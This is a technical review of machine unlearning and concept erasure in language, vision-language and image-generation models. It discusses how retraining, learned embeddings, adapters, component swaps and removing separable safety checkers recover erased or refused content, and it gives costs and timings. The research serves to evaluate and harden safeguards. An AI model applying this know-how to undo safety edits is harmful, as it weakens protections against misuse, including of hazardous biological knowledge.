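| Three ordinary tokens, as in UnlearnDiffAtk | 47 bits |
| 64 ordinary tokens, as in RECORD | 998 bits |
| One learned word embedding | 12,288 bits |
| A starting latent, as in TINA | 262,144 bits |
| A full set of conditioning embeddings | 946,176 bits |

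The last figure is about 118 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph, though denoisers can probably use only a fraction of these amounts. 47 bits is enough to name a church but hardly enough to describe what one looks like, so if three added tokens make the generator draw churches again, it must have kept most of what it needed to draw them. A high recovery rate with conditioning embeddings is much weaker evidence that the generator kept that knowledge.

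### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The most careful use of held-out questions comes from a test that changes the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ are the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0.$$

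Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had properly unlearned the year should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

The weights can't be checked for this directly, so they test it as follows:

1. The tester collects facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated events.
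2. The developer unlearns all of them.
3. The tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts (628 multiple-choice questions), a set called $T$.
4. The tester asks about the remaining fifth (157 questions), called $V$.

Retraining on $T$ may also restore the model's answers on $V$ if the edit only taught it to withhold facts of this kind, but it shouldn't if the facts are gone. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) similarly requires that the training data for its relearning attacks not directly inform the test questions.

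Deeb and Roger applied the test to Llama 3 after three kinds of unlearning: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three methods, as long as unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy elsewhere by no more than 5%. For invented birthdays added by fine-tuning, the rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods.

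The recovery rate is easy to misread because guessing alone keeps it above zero. With four options, guessing scores 25%, so if the original model scores 80%, a model that can only guess still gets a recovery rate of 31%. An 88% recovery rate then means an accuracy of 70.4%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score. This still supports the conclusion about facts from original training, though a little less strongly than the 88% figure suggests.

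On the birthdays, models unlearned with gradient difference or training on wrong answers are hard to distinguish from a model that never saw them. Their recovery rates are below 35%, and because accuracy can't exceed 100%, their accuracies must be below 35% too. A Llama 3 that had never seen the birthdays reached up to 31.2% after retraining on $T$, and the margin of error is as large as 5.5 percentage points. The 31.2% may also come from guessing, since the procedure keeps the best score from six learning rates and six passes through the data, and the best of 36 tries can easily be a few points above the 25% expected by chance.

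This matters for TOFU, which also adds its facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are shallower and easier to remove, so a method that succeeds on them may fail on what a model learned in its original training. However, they tested only one fine-tuned set. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the unlearned answers. The result reversed when they removed the duplicates, which they found because of a reviewer's question. They don't explain why so few errors had such a large effect.

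They also checked that the test can detect knowledge known to be in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so what the first half had learned stayed in place. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ brought it back to 83%.

A low score on $V$ still doesn't prove removal. As Deeb and Roger acknowledge, an edit might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and retraining on some facts would then not recover the others. The design also doesn't suit skills such as programming, where practice on one exercise helps with the next.

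### Controls and the errors they exclude

The same split would work for soft prompts, with a vector learned on $T$ instead of fine-tuning. The other controls are still needed because each rules out a different mistake.

| Control | Error it excludes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained baseline | Counting guesses, test-taking tricks and supplied answers as retained knowledge | The baseline's training data may contain the concept after all |
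| Held-out items | Counting answers that the tester put into the vector or the weights | The model may guess, or infer one item from another |
| Random targets | Assuming that an attack is too weak to supply the answer | The attack may have had the room and not used it |
| Limits on the number and size of vectors | Mistaking an attack's capacity for the model's knowledge | Short answers fit under almost any limit |
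| Effort compared across models | Treating every success as recovery, however long the search took | The measure may be too coarse to separate any models |

Evaluators should try random targets on every model they compare, since an edit that damages a model may also change how easily vectors steer it. Model size also matters. Tarasov and colleagues fitted 512 tokens into one vector for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 774 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so a difference in the effort an attack takes on models of different sizes may have nothing to do with unlearning.

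Limiting the number of vectors achieves little when one is enough. The tester can also limit each vector, for instance by storing its numbers less precisely or keeping it close to the embedding of a real word. To prevent the attack from supplying a 20-bit name, the limit would have to be below 20 bits, which would probably stop the attack from working at all. A better test is to tighten the limit gradually on the original, unlearned and never-trained models and see whether the attack's success rates diverge.

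TOFU would allow most of these controls in one experiment. A tester could train a single soft prompt on the answers about half of the unlearned authors, then ask all three models about the other half. The tester has to split the questions by author, because one answer about a writer often reveals another. If the unlearned model then clearly beat the never-trained one, lucky guesses and answers supplied by the prompt would both be unlikely explanations.

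## Models that join an image encoder to a language model

Chatbot users normally can't append a soft prompt to a question, but many can attach a picture. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, turns the picture into vectors and feeds them to its language model alongside the word embeddings. This gives ordinary users some control over continuous inputs and a second way to reach material that the developer may have used only text to remove.

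### From pixels to the language model

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write the usual design as

$$e_I=V(x_I),\qquad e_{IT}=P(e_I),\qquad y=L(e_T,\,e_{IT}).$$

The image encoder $V$ turns the image $x_I$ into feature vectors $e_I$. The projector $P$, often a small network, converts these into vectors with the same dimension as word embeddings. The language model $L$ takes the converted vectors and $e_T$, the word embeddings of the question, as input and generates the answer $y$.

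In LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, the encoder comes from CLIP and the projector has two layers. An image of 336 × 336 pixels becomes 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. InstructBLIP instead compresses every image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS adds cross-attention layers through which the language model receives image information.

Uploading an image gives less control than full embedding access. A LLaVA-1.5 image has 338,688 pixel values, but the projector outputs about 2.36 million numbers, so most settings of those numbers correspond to no image. Using gradients to find a useful image also requires the model's weights, although anyone can upload the resulting image. But an image can supply an answer as easily as a learned vector can, since a tester could upload a photograph of the answer written on paper.

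The formula also shows which edits an attacker can bypass. A typed question without an image never passes through $V$ or $P$, so editing them can't change the answer. An attacker who can supply projected vectors can run the original encoder and projector on a picture and give the result to the language model. A model edited only in $V$ or $P$ then answers as it did before the edits. Similarly, editing an image generator's text encoder has no effect when an attacker bypasses that encoder. An edit to the language model affects all these routes.

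There seems to be no published audit from 2025 or 2026 that searches over the projected vectors directly. The closest work changes pixels or weights. *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses altered versions of the images and reads the model's intermediate layers, *AUVIC* (2025) trains its edit against perturbed images, and *POPS* (2026) recovers unlearned material by fine-tuning. The evaluation framework in *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes image perturbations among its many attacks but no search over projected vectors. It is therefore unknown how well unlearned vision-language models resist attackers with full embedding access.

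### Refusals carry over from text to images

Chakraborty and colleagues found that unlearning on text alone can also protect against attacks that use images. They trained only the language model part of two LLaVA models, using written harmful requests. The loss made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely, while keeping answers to ordinary questions close to the original ones.

A safety classifier, Llama Guard, then judged the replies to two sets of attacks that combine images with text. For LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 75.7% to 7.5% on one set and from 37.5% to 1.8% on the other. Accuracy on ordinary questions about images stayed at about 68%. The encoder and projector were frozen, so each image still produced the same vectors, and the improvement must come from the language model. However, the tests did not include images adapted to the edited model, which a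 determined attacker would use.

Unlearning on pairs of images and text did worse, at 28.5% and 21.0%, and took more than six times as long. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that using pairs adds no benefit. However, the paired training set was small and contained only pictures of written requests, so the comparison may reflect the choice of data more than the use of images.

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning carries over from text to images and from images to text, using the same kind of loss. Unlearning on text again carried over, and fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded on a set of harmful requests shown as images. Unlearning on images was less reliable against 72 typed requests.

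| Model | Typed requests not refused, before → after | Replies flagged by Llama Guard, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 73.6 → 40.3% | 36.1 → 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 95.2 → 3.1% | 15.3 → 2.8% |
| IDEFICS | 100.0 → 31.9% | 31.9 → 9.7% |

The columns differ so much because "not refused" includes gibberish and Llama Guard missed about half of the replies that human judges considered unsafe. Balaji and colleagues attribute InstructBLIP's good result to its 32-vector bottleneck, which ties images closely to text. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their image encoders and training.

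When they edited only the encoder or only the connection between the two parts, typed requests succeeded as often as before. They take this as evidence that the harmful behaviour is in the language model. But LLaVA's design guarantees this result, because typed requests never pass through the edited parts.

Balaji and colleagues also showed the text-unlearned models 90 new images of written requests, in styles that included role-play, obfuscation and other languages. The models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of them, and Llama Guard flagged 16% to 39% of the replies. Their conclusion that most of the unlearned behaviour is recoverable is too strong, because the 58% to 69% figures count any reply without a stock refusal phrase, and they give no scores for the models before unlearning. The same models had resisted the earlier set of written requests in images, so the new styles may matter more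 than the use of pictures. Giving the models the same 90 requests as text would have helped to settle this. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) has a more suitable design for private facts, with 650 test questions given both as text and as images.

### Facts about people: MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR

*Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for forgetting particular people, which is different from refusing a kind of request. It contains profiles of 500 invented people with generated faces, and of 153 real celebrities to check for side effects. Each profile has seven questions with an image and seven in text only. The developer first trains a model on the invented people, then has it unlearn 5%, 10% or 15% of them. Another test set changes the pose of the faces and rewords the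 questions.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 after it unlearned 5% of the people by gradient ascent. GPT-4o scored the factuality of written answers from 1 to 10.

| Test | People to forget, before → after | People to keep, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 51.7 → 44.4% | 46.1 → 39.1% |
| Fill in the blank | 25.8 → 17.2% | 27.8 → 19.0% |
| Factuality | 6.8 → 3.4 | 6.4 → 3.0 |

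The model lost as much about the people it should have remembered as about those it should have forgotten, so this looks more like general damage than unlearning. Liu and colleagues found that gradient ascent on text alone lowered written-answer and fill-in scores more than gradient ascent on images and text together, even when the questions came with images. The combined version worked better on multiple-choice questions with images. General damage would complicate the comparison between routes, because it would lower scores on both whether or not the model had forgotten anyone in particular.

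Some of the benchmark's measures are weak too. Chen, He and colleagues tested how well 13 measures separate models trained on the target people from models that never saw them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Multiple choice scored 0.604, fill-in-the-blank 0.626, and BLEU, which measures word overlap, 0.910. Their own combined forgetting score hardly differs between the two reference models they report. The trained model scored 0.687 and the never-trained one 0.696.

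*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds faces to TOFU's invented authors, with 3,770 captioned images alongside 4,000 text questions. A LLaVA model learned all of this data and then unlearned 20 authors using their texts, their images or both. The forget score combines word overlap, the probability of the right answer and a comparison of true with false answers, and is based partly on tasks with images. It was 0.35 before unlearning and 0.19 for a model never trained on those 20 authors. The table gives the forget score, followed in brackets by the score for retained authors, which was 0.51 before unlearning.

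| Method | Unlearned from text | Unlearned from images | Unlearned from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK (trains "I don't know" answers) | 0.39 (0.50) | 0.35 (0.45) | 0.33 (0.46) |
| DPO (trains a preference for such answers) | 0.42 (0.45) | 0.23 (0.49) | 0.28 (0.47) |
| LLMU (gradient ascent plus such answers) | 0.40 (0.46) | 0.37 (0.50) | 0.33 (0.48) |
| NPO | 0.29 (0.51) | 0.24 (0.43) | 0.00 (0.00) |

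Three of these four methods left the forget score above its starting value when they used only text. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning text and images together works better than unlearning either alone, but DPO did best with images alone, and NPO on both destroyed what the model should have kept. Small differences in this table are unreliable, since the paper elsewhere gives a different figure, 0.22, for what appears to be the same joint DPO run. For gradient difference on text and images together, the retained score is 0.00 in one place and 0.51 in another.

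### Why the two sets of results differ

LLMU's loss has the same three terms as the one Chakraborty and colleagues used. In their tests, refusals learned from text carried over to images, but in CLEAR, applying the loss to text alone failed to make the model forget authors. The two studies used different training settings, but the form of the loss can't explain why their results differed.

A more likely explanation is that the models were unlearning different things. Refusal suits every harmful request, so the language model can learn to refuse whenever an input seems harmful, whether it arrives as text or an image. Facts about a person, however, depend on many separate associations. Training on text may weaken the link from an author's name to a birthplace but leave the link from the face to the name intact. Dontsov and colleagues similarly object that Chakraborty and colleagues, by using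 safety datasets, mixed the suppression of harmful outputs with the removal of particular data. Refusal is also weak evidence that knowledge has been removed from the model.

It also matters which part of the model is edited. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on photographs of ten celebrities, three of whom the model had to forget. The best was HFRU, which trains only the image encoder. The edited model failed to name the forgotten celebrities in 99.7% of cases and still named the others 99.1% of the time. But every question included a photograph of a face, and because HFRU leaves the language model unchanged, text-only questions about the same celebrities should get the same answers as before.

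*Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a clearer example of an edit that works mainly through one input route. On a variant of CLEAR, its method cut leakage from 50.3 to 7.4 when the question came with the right person's image. With someone else's image, leakage fell only from 22.5 to 19.0, and with a blank image from 15.5 to 13.2. The edited model therefore leaked less when given the right face than when given a wrong one or none. A model that had never seen the person would not be expected to show this difference, so the edit probably suppresses the answer when the model recognises the face.

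### Edits that cover both routes

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier methods removed facts from answers to questions with images but left some of those facts available through text. Different neurons respond to the two kinds of input, so its method, MANU, chooses which neurons to prune for each kind. In the comparison by Chen, He and colleagues, MANU's forgetting score was 0.684, about the same as before unlearning. This isn't strong evidence against MANU, because the never-trained model scored only 0.012 higher.

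Balaji and colleagues' method, CrossInf, edits only the parts of the language model that most affect both routes. After CrossInf unlearning on images, Llama Guard flagged 1.4% of LLaVA's replies to typed requests, down from 13.9%, but the share of requests that LLaVA did not refuse rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. Balaji and colleagues attribute the rise to incoherent replies that contain no refusal phrase. Also editing the connection between the image encoder and the language model brought no consistent gain.

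MMUnlearner also selects which weights to change. In Lin and colleagues' basic test, a model treated with it named none of the forgotten celebrities and 86.9% of the others. When asked whether a supplied name matched a forgotten celebrity's face, however, the model answered yes in 41% of cases. It may still have recognised the faces, or it may have tended to answer yes. Pairing faces with wrong names in the question would distinguish between these explanations.

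Some edits seem to hold up when attackers retrain the model. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that retraining on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on the forgotten questions only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

### Unlearning inside CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. For $N$ pairs of normalised vectors $u_i$ (image) and $v_i$ (caption), half of the training loss is

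$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(u_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(u_i\cdot v_j/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates right from wrong captions. The other half does the same with images and captions swapped. *CLIPErase* (2024) defines unlearning as breaking this match for chosen pairs, so that a search for the caption no longer finds the picture.

That definition isn't enough for systems that reuse only half of CLIP. Moving the caption's vector can break its match with the image, but this leaves the image encoder unchanged, and that is the only part LLaVA uses. Similarly, an edit to the image encoder can break the match without affecting Stable Diffusion, which uses only the text encoder. LLaVA-1.5 takes its features from the image encoder's second-to-last layer, so an edit confined to the final layer would have no effect on it. A developer therefore has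 to test each reused encoder in the system that uses it.

*MUNBa* (2024) removed a class of pets from CLIP and put the edited text encoder into Stable Diffusion. A classifier then found that class in none of the generated images. Like other text-encoder edits, this one would not stop an attacker who supplies conditioning embeddings from the original encoder. Another example shows how much the output depends on the encoder. Given the prompt "A photo of Persian", the original generator drew a rug, while the one with the edited encoder drew a Persian cat. *MUNBa* describes this as learning new information, but the denoiser must already have been able to draw Persian cats.

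## What open weights add to the attacker's choices

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, delete the software around it or swap one component for another. The value of an edit's resistance to learned embeddings therefore depends on how people access the model.

### Three ways to reach a model

| Setting | What the user controls | Earlier results that apply | What the operator still controls |
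|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service, text only | The words, the number of attempts, sometimes the random seed | Adversarial prompts, paraphrases, repeated sampling | Every component and every filter |
| Hosted service that accepts embeddings or adapters | All of that, plus uploaded vectors or small weight changes | Textual inversion, soft prompts, and conditioning embeddings if the service takes them | The filters and most of the weights |
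| Downloaded weights | Everything | All of them, plus relearning and component replacement | Nothing |

An attacker can't submit learned vectors to a text-only service, but can submit prompts found with RECORD or UnlearnDiffAtk. Finding such a prompt takes either a copy of the edited model or trial and error, but the attacker can then share the prompt as plain text.

If a service accepts uploads, sharing an attack is nearly as easy, because one learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is 768 numbers, or about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each. The attacker still needs a model to learn the word on. If the operator has privately edited a public model, the attacker could use the public original, but tests by Weng's group showed that words learned this way often fail on the edited version.

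Many people also share adapters, which are small files of weight changes. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing matrix:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 4, $A$ and $B$ together hold 6,144 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W$. A service that accepts adapters lets users change the model's weights, even if it never releases those weights. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* describes a 3.57-megabyte adapter that restores an erased concept in Flux. A full set of conditioning embeddings from Flux's T5 encoder can hold 256 × 4,096 numbers, or about 4.2 megabytes at four bytes each, so the adapter can be a smaller file than the embeddings.

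### Safeguards that sit in a separable part

Some safeguards work only if the user leaves them in place. The safety checker that CompVis released with Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a separate component, and the generator runs without it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) make the same point about safety classifiers around open models in general in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

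Negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion are parts of the sampling procedure. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance, so the sampler moves away from what the negative prompt describes. Safe Latent Diffusion adds further guidance away from unwanted content. Neither changes the weights, so a user with a local copy of the model can run the ordinary sampler instead. Pham and colleagues' learned words bypassed both methods, but that result matters only where an operator runs the sampler for the user.

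An edited text encoder is just as easy to remove when the denoiser is unedited. HiRM and AdvUnlearn both leave the denoiser unchanged, and the original CLIP encoder is public, so a user can put it back without training anything. On a hosted service that accepts only word embeddings, the user can't do this because every request passes through the operator's encoder, so the edit can still be a real obstacle there.

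A user can also reverse UCE by copying the old key and value matrices from the public model. Anyone who has the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 doesn't need to attack an edited version. Edits can keep a concept from people who download a model only if the developer never released the original.

In language models, a removable safeguard can be a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors placed in front of the input. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained Llama 2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then learned 10 to 50 vectors that make it answer "neutral" or "unknown" for reviews about certain people. With these vectors, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 13.0% on the training reviews to be forgotten and stayed above 99% on the others. Learning the vectors didn't change the model's weights, so leaving them out restores the 99.7% accuracy.

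Even with the vectors in place, the method doesn't amount to removal. The model had classified new reviews about the same people with 96.1% accuracy, so a model retrained without the forgotten reviews would probably still classify most of them correctly. The 13.0% accuracy on the forgotten reviews therefore means that the vectors steer the model away from right answers it could reach without having trained on those reviews.

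### Relearning erased images

When the safeguard is in the weights, an attacker can train the model further until the concept returns. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this in two ways to models edited with ESD and UCE. The first reversed ESD's training, so that the model learned to move towards the concept when given its name. The second used DreamBooth, which changes the weights to tie a rare word to a few example pictures. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased object, averaged over ten objects. The unedited model scored 74.9%.

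| Edit | Before relearning | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Liu and Zhang timed the process for cassette players, and every run took less than seven minutes on one consumer graphics card. They conclude that the edits only suppress concepts.

*LURE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restored several erased objects at once, also on one consumer graphics card, using three pictures of each. After UCE had erased four objects, the classifier recognised them in at most 0.2% of images, and relearning raised this to between 92% and 100%. Part of this increase comes from selection, because LURE checks each image during generation and accepts it only if a second classifier identifies the intended object. In a test on three objects, tench was recognised in 69.6% of images with this check and 36.2% without it. Ordinary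 training on all three objects together brought back tench in only 13.2% of images and English springers in 9.6%, so the result depends heavily on how the attacker trains.

*Concept Score Relearning* (Tae, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one objective for both Stable Diffusion and Flux. On models with nudity erased, the method raised the average detection rate from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion and from 7.6% to 50.5% on Flux. It needs no outside pictures because the unedited model generates them and also acts as the teacher. At the basic setting, the edited model learns to copy the original's predictions for the concept. A model that had never seen the concept could learn to copy them too, so recovery by this method is weak evidence of what the edit left behind. The method is also odd as a practical attack, since an attacker who has the unedited model can use that model directly.

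How long an edit lasts also depends on which part the attacker retrains. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes a test in which adapters were trained on the denoiser to bring back Van Gogh's style. The share of AdvUnlearn's images free of the style fell from 92% to 72.5% after 100 training steps. For ESD, UCE and two other edits, the share after 100 steps was between 1.5% and 18.5%. For CeFlune, the paper's own edit, it fell from 99% to zero.

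AdvUnlearn's denoiser could draw Van Gogh's style all along, although the method looks by far the most durable in this test. The adapters had to make the denoiser respond to an edited encoder's output, but an attacker could have restored the original encoder without any training.

### Why fast relearning needs a baseline

None of these relearning tests includes a never-trained baseline, and speed means little without one. Suppose that an edited model needs $N_{\text{edited}}$ training examples to match the original, and a comparable model that never saw the concept needs $N_{\text{never}}$. Relearning is evidence of retained knowledge only if

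$$N_{\text{edited}}<N_{\text{never}}.$$

If both models need three pictures, the test has shown only that three pictures are enough to teach the concept.

An edited model that regains a painting style after further training may well have learned it from the new pictures. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on photographs only, then trained adapters on 9 to 50 paintings by each of 17 artists. Asked which pictures better matched an artist's style, 76.2% of people preferred the adapted model to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. The adapted model also did about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of adapter. A model with almost no exposure to art can therefore learn a style from a couple of dozen paintings, so the return of Van Gogh's style after training on Van Gogh pictures is weak evidence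 about what an edit removed. The number of paintings or training steps each model needs would be a better measure.

An attacker with the weights can also train the edited model further on pictures that leave out the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited model on pictures of other celebrities. They did the same with automobiles, ships and birds. The table shows how often the erased concepts appeared before and after this further training. MACE combines an exact edit of the cross-attention layers, like UCE's, with some further training.

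| Edit | Celebrities, before → after | Objects, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0% | 19.2 → 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3% | 0.2 → 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1% | 4.5 → 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4% | 2.3 → 3.0% |

For ESD and EraseDiff, this is much better evidence of retention than LURE's higher rates. A model can't learn one particular actor's face from pictures of other people, so the face must have already been in the edited model. The object results are slightly weaker evidence, since a photograph of something else may have a car in the background.

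UCE hardly changed, although its equation implies that the denoiser can nearly always still draw the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues show for a simplified linear model that a concept's return depends on how much the new training changes the same directions in the model that the erasure changed. Training on other faces may not change the few directions that UCE altered. Whatever the reason, a concept that does not return after unrelated training may still be in the model.

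### Tampering with language models

Che and colleagues' comparison of eight unlearning methods is the most systematic for language models. The table gives accuracy on their biology test, where guessing scores 25%. It leaves out the two versions of RMU, whose results appeared earlier. Fluency is a score out of ten for written answers.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Fluency |
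|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, withstood the attacks, but its fluency score shows that the resulting model could barely write.

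These attacks trained models on biology papers or Wikipedia text, not on the test questions. It seems unlikely that 128 passages could teach a model most of what a biology test covers. However, training on biology text might also improve a model's guesses, and the comparison doesn't include a model that lacked the knowledge from the start. A set of models trained on filtered data comes close to providing one.

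### Removing the data before training

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. Their filter searches every document for listed terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version discards every document with at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the main training set. In the milder version, used for the last phase of training, a classifier reviews the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and did not lower general test scores.

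They then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text on the missing topic, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models given safeguards after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues call representation rerouting, but gave the filtered models no new ability on the topic. Since those articles did not contain enough biology to teach the topic, the model with circuit breaking must have kept the knowledge, which supports the same reading of Che and colleagues' results.

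Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $50, and under $100 in any case, if the attacker already has suitable data. They treat 10,000 steps as the point of recovery, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report it as the extent of their models' resistance. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap but argue that the data may be the real obstacle. The benchmark they used, together with its text collection, cost its developers over $200,000 to build.

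Maiwald and colleagues' experiments support the more pessimistic view, at least where the data is available. They trained protein language models, which predict amino-acid sequences, without viral proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data almost entirely restored performance. The cost of fine-tuning rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters.

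In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the effect of filtering last longer. They filtered out medical text as a stand-in for a hazardous topic, and every 50 training steps they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The results below are for models with about 1 billion parameters.

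| Model | Medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtered, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtered word by word | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtered, with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 million tokens |

All four amounts are far smaller than the 305 million tokens used in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The difference is probably due mainly to the measure, because a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and phrasing, without learning many facts.

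The last row also shows a problem with using relearning as a test. A model trained with gradient ascent needs 20 times as much text to relearn medicine as one that is only filtered, so gradient ascent seems to make the subject harder to learn. Slow relearning therefore can't prove that an edit removed knowledge, since the edit may have hidden the knowledge and also made relearning harder. Fast relearning is more informative. It suggests that the knowledge was still there, provided that a never-trained model learns more slowly.

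### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use knowledge that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 biology questions, then asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. Filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking prevented this and could be combined with filtering, but no defence they tried held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given passages with the questions. They note that the model may add little in such cases, because a person who can find the passage can also read it.

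Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts but not to produce toxic language. Painting styles may be closer to toxic language, since a model can assemble a style from colours and textures in ordinary photographs. That would explain why Blank Canvas Diffusion learned styles so easily.

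The filter behind that generator also shows how hard it is to remove art from a set of images. Ren and colleagues began with a collection already meant to consist of photographs. They removed images whose captions mentioned art, then images that CLIP scored as similar to art-related terms, which left 9.11 million. In a sample of 10,000 images, the number containing any artwork fell from 315 to about 70, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 0.03%, or about 2,700 paintings in the whole set. They estimate that 32.9% of the images in a collection used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4, or over 191 million, contain artwork.

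Even so, this is a much better never-trained baseline than most studies have. Training it took 11,432 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is also a weaker generator, with an FID of 23.6 on a standard set of photographs compared with 12.5 for Stable Diffusion. That weakness will account for some of the differences between the two models.

### Whether resistance to embeddings still matters

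Anyone who has an open-weight model's file can retrain it in minutes, so one could argue that blocking a weaker attack, such as learned embeddings, protects nobody. The usual reply is that resistance makes the attacker work harder and that embedding attacks help to diagnose what an edit left behind.

The argument that an edit makes attacks take more effort is weak for downloaded weights. If the edit stops learned words but not relearning, an attacker can restore the concept in perhaps seven minutes on a consumer graphics card. Only one person has to do this, because everyone else can download the resulting adapter. The argument is much stronger for a service that accepts embeddings but not adapters. Users of such a service can't retrain the model, so whether the concept comes back may depend on how well the edit resists learned words.

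A better reason to run embedding attacks on open models is to test whether the model still holds the removed concept. A learned word for Stable Diffusion is about 3 kilobytes, while the adapter for Flux is 3.57 megabytes, more than 1,000 times as large. The adapter can therefore store more of the concept itself. Recovering images of churches with the learned word is better evidence that the model retained the concept than recovering them with the adapter.

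Ren and colleagues' results support testing with fixed weights. With adapters, which change the weights, the generator trained on photographs and Stable Diffusion imitated painters about equally well. StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation without training the model, scored 0.47 for style similarity on Stable Diffusion and only 0.22 on the photograph-trained generator. Some of that gap may be because the photograph-trained generator is weaker, but only the test with fixed weights distinguished the model that had seen paintings from the one that hadn't.

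Tampering is more useful when an operator wants a cautious estimate of risk. Che and colleagues compared attacks on 65 unlearned models, and the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five text attacks on 64 of them. On 60 of the 65, it also did at least as well as a separate text attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from the rest of the team. An operator that keeps its weights private can therefore use fine-tuning to estimate how well text attacks might work, even if users can never fine-tune the model.

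Developers who release weights need to test erasure against both learned word embeddings and further training, because the results can disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, learned embeddings never made a model generate tench after ScissorHands had erased it. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues erased celebrities with ScissorHands and then trained the model on other faces, the share of images showing the erased celebrities rose from 7.5% to 89.3%.

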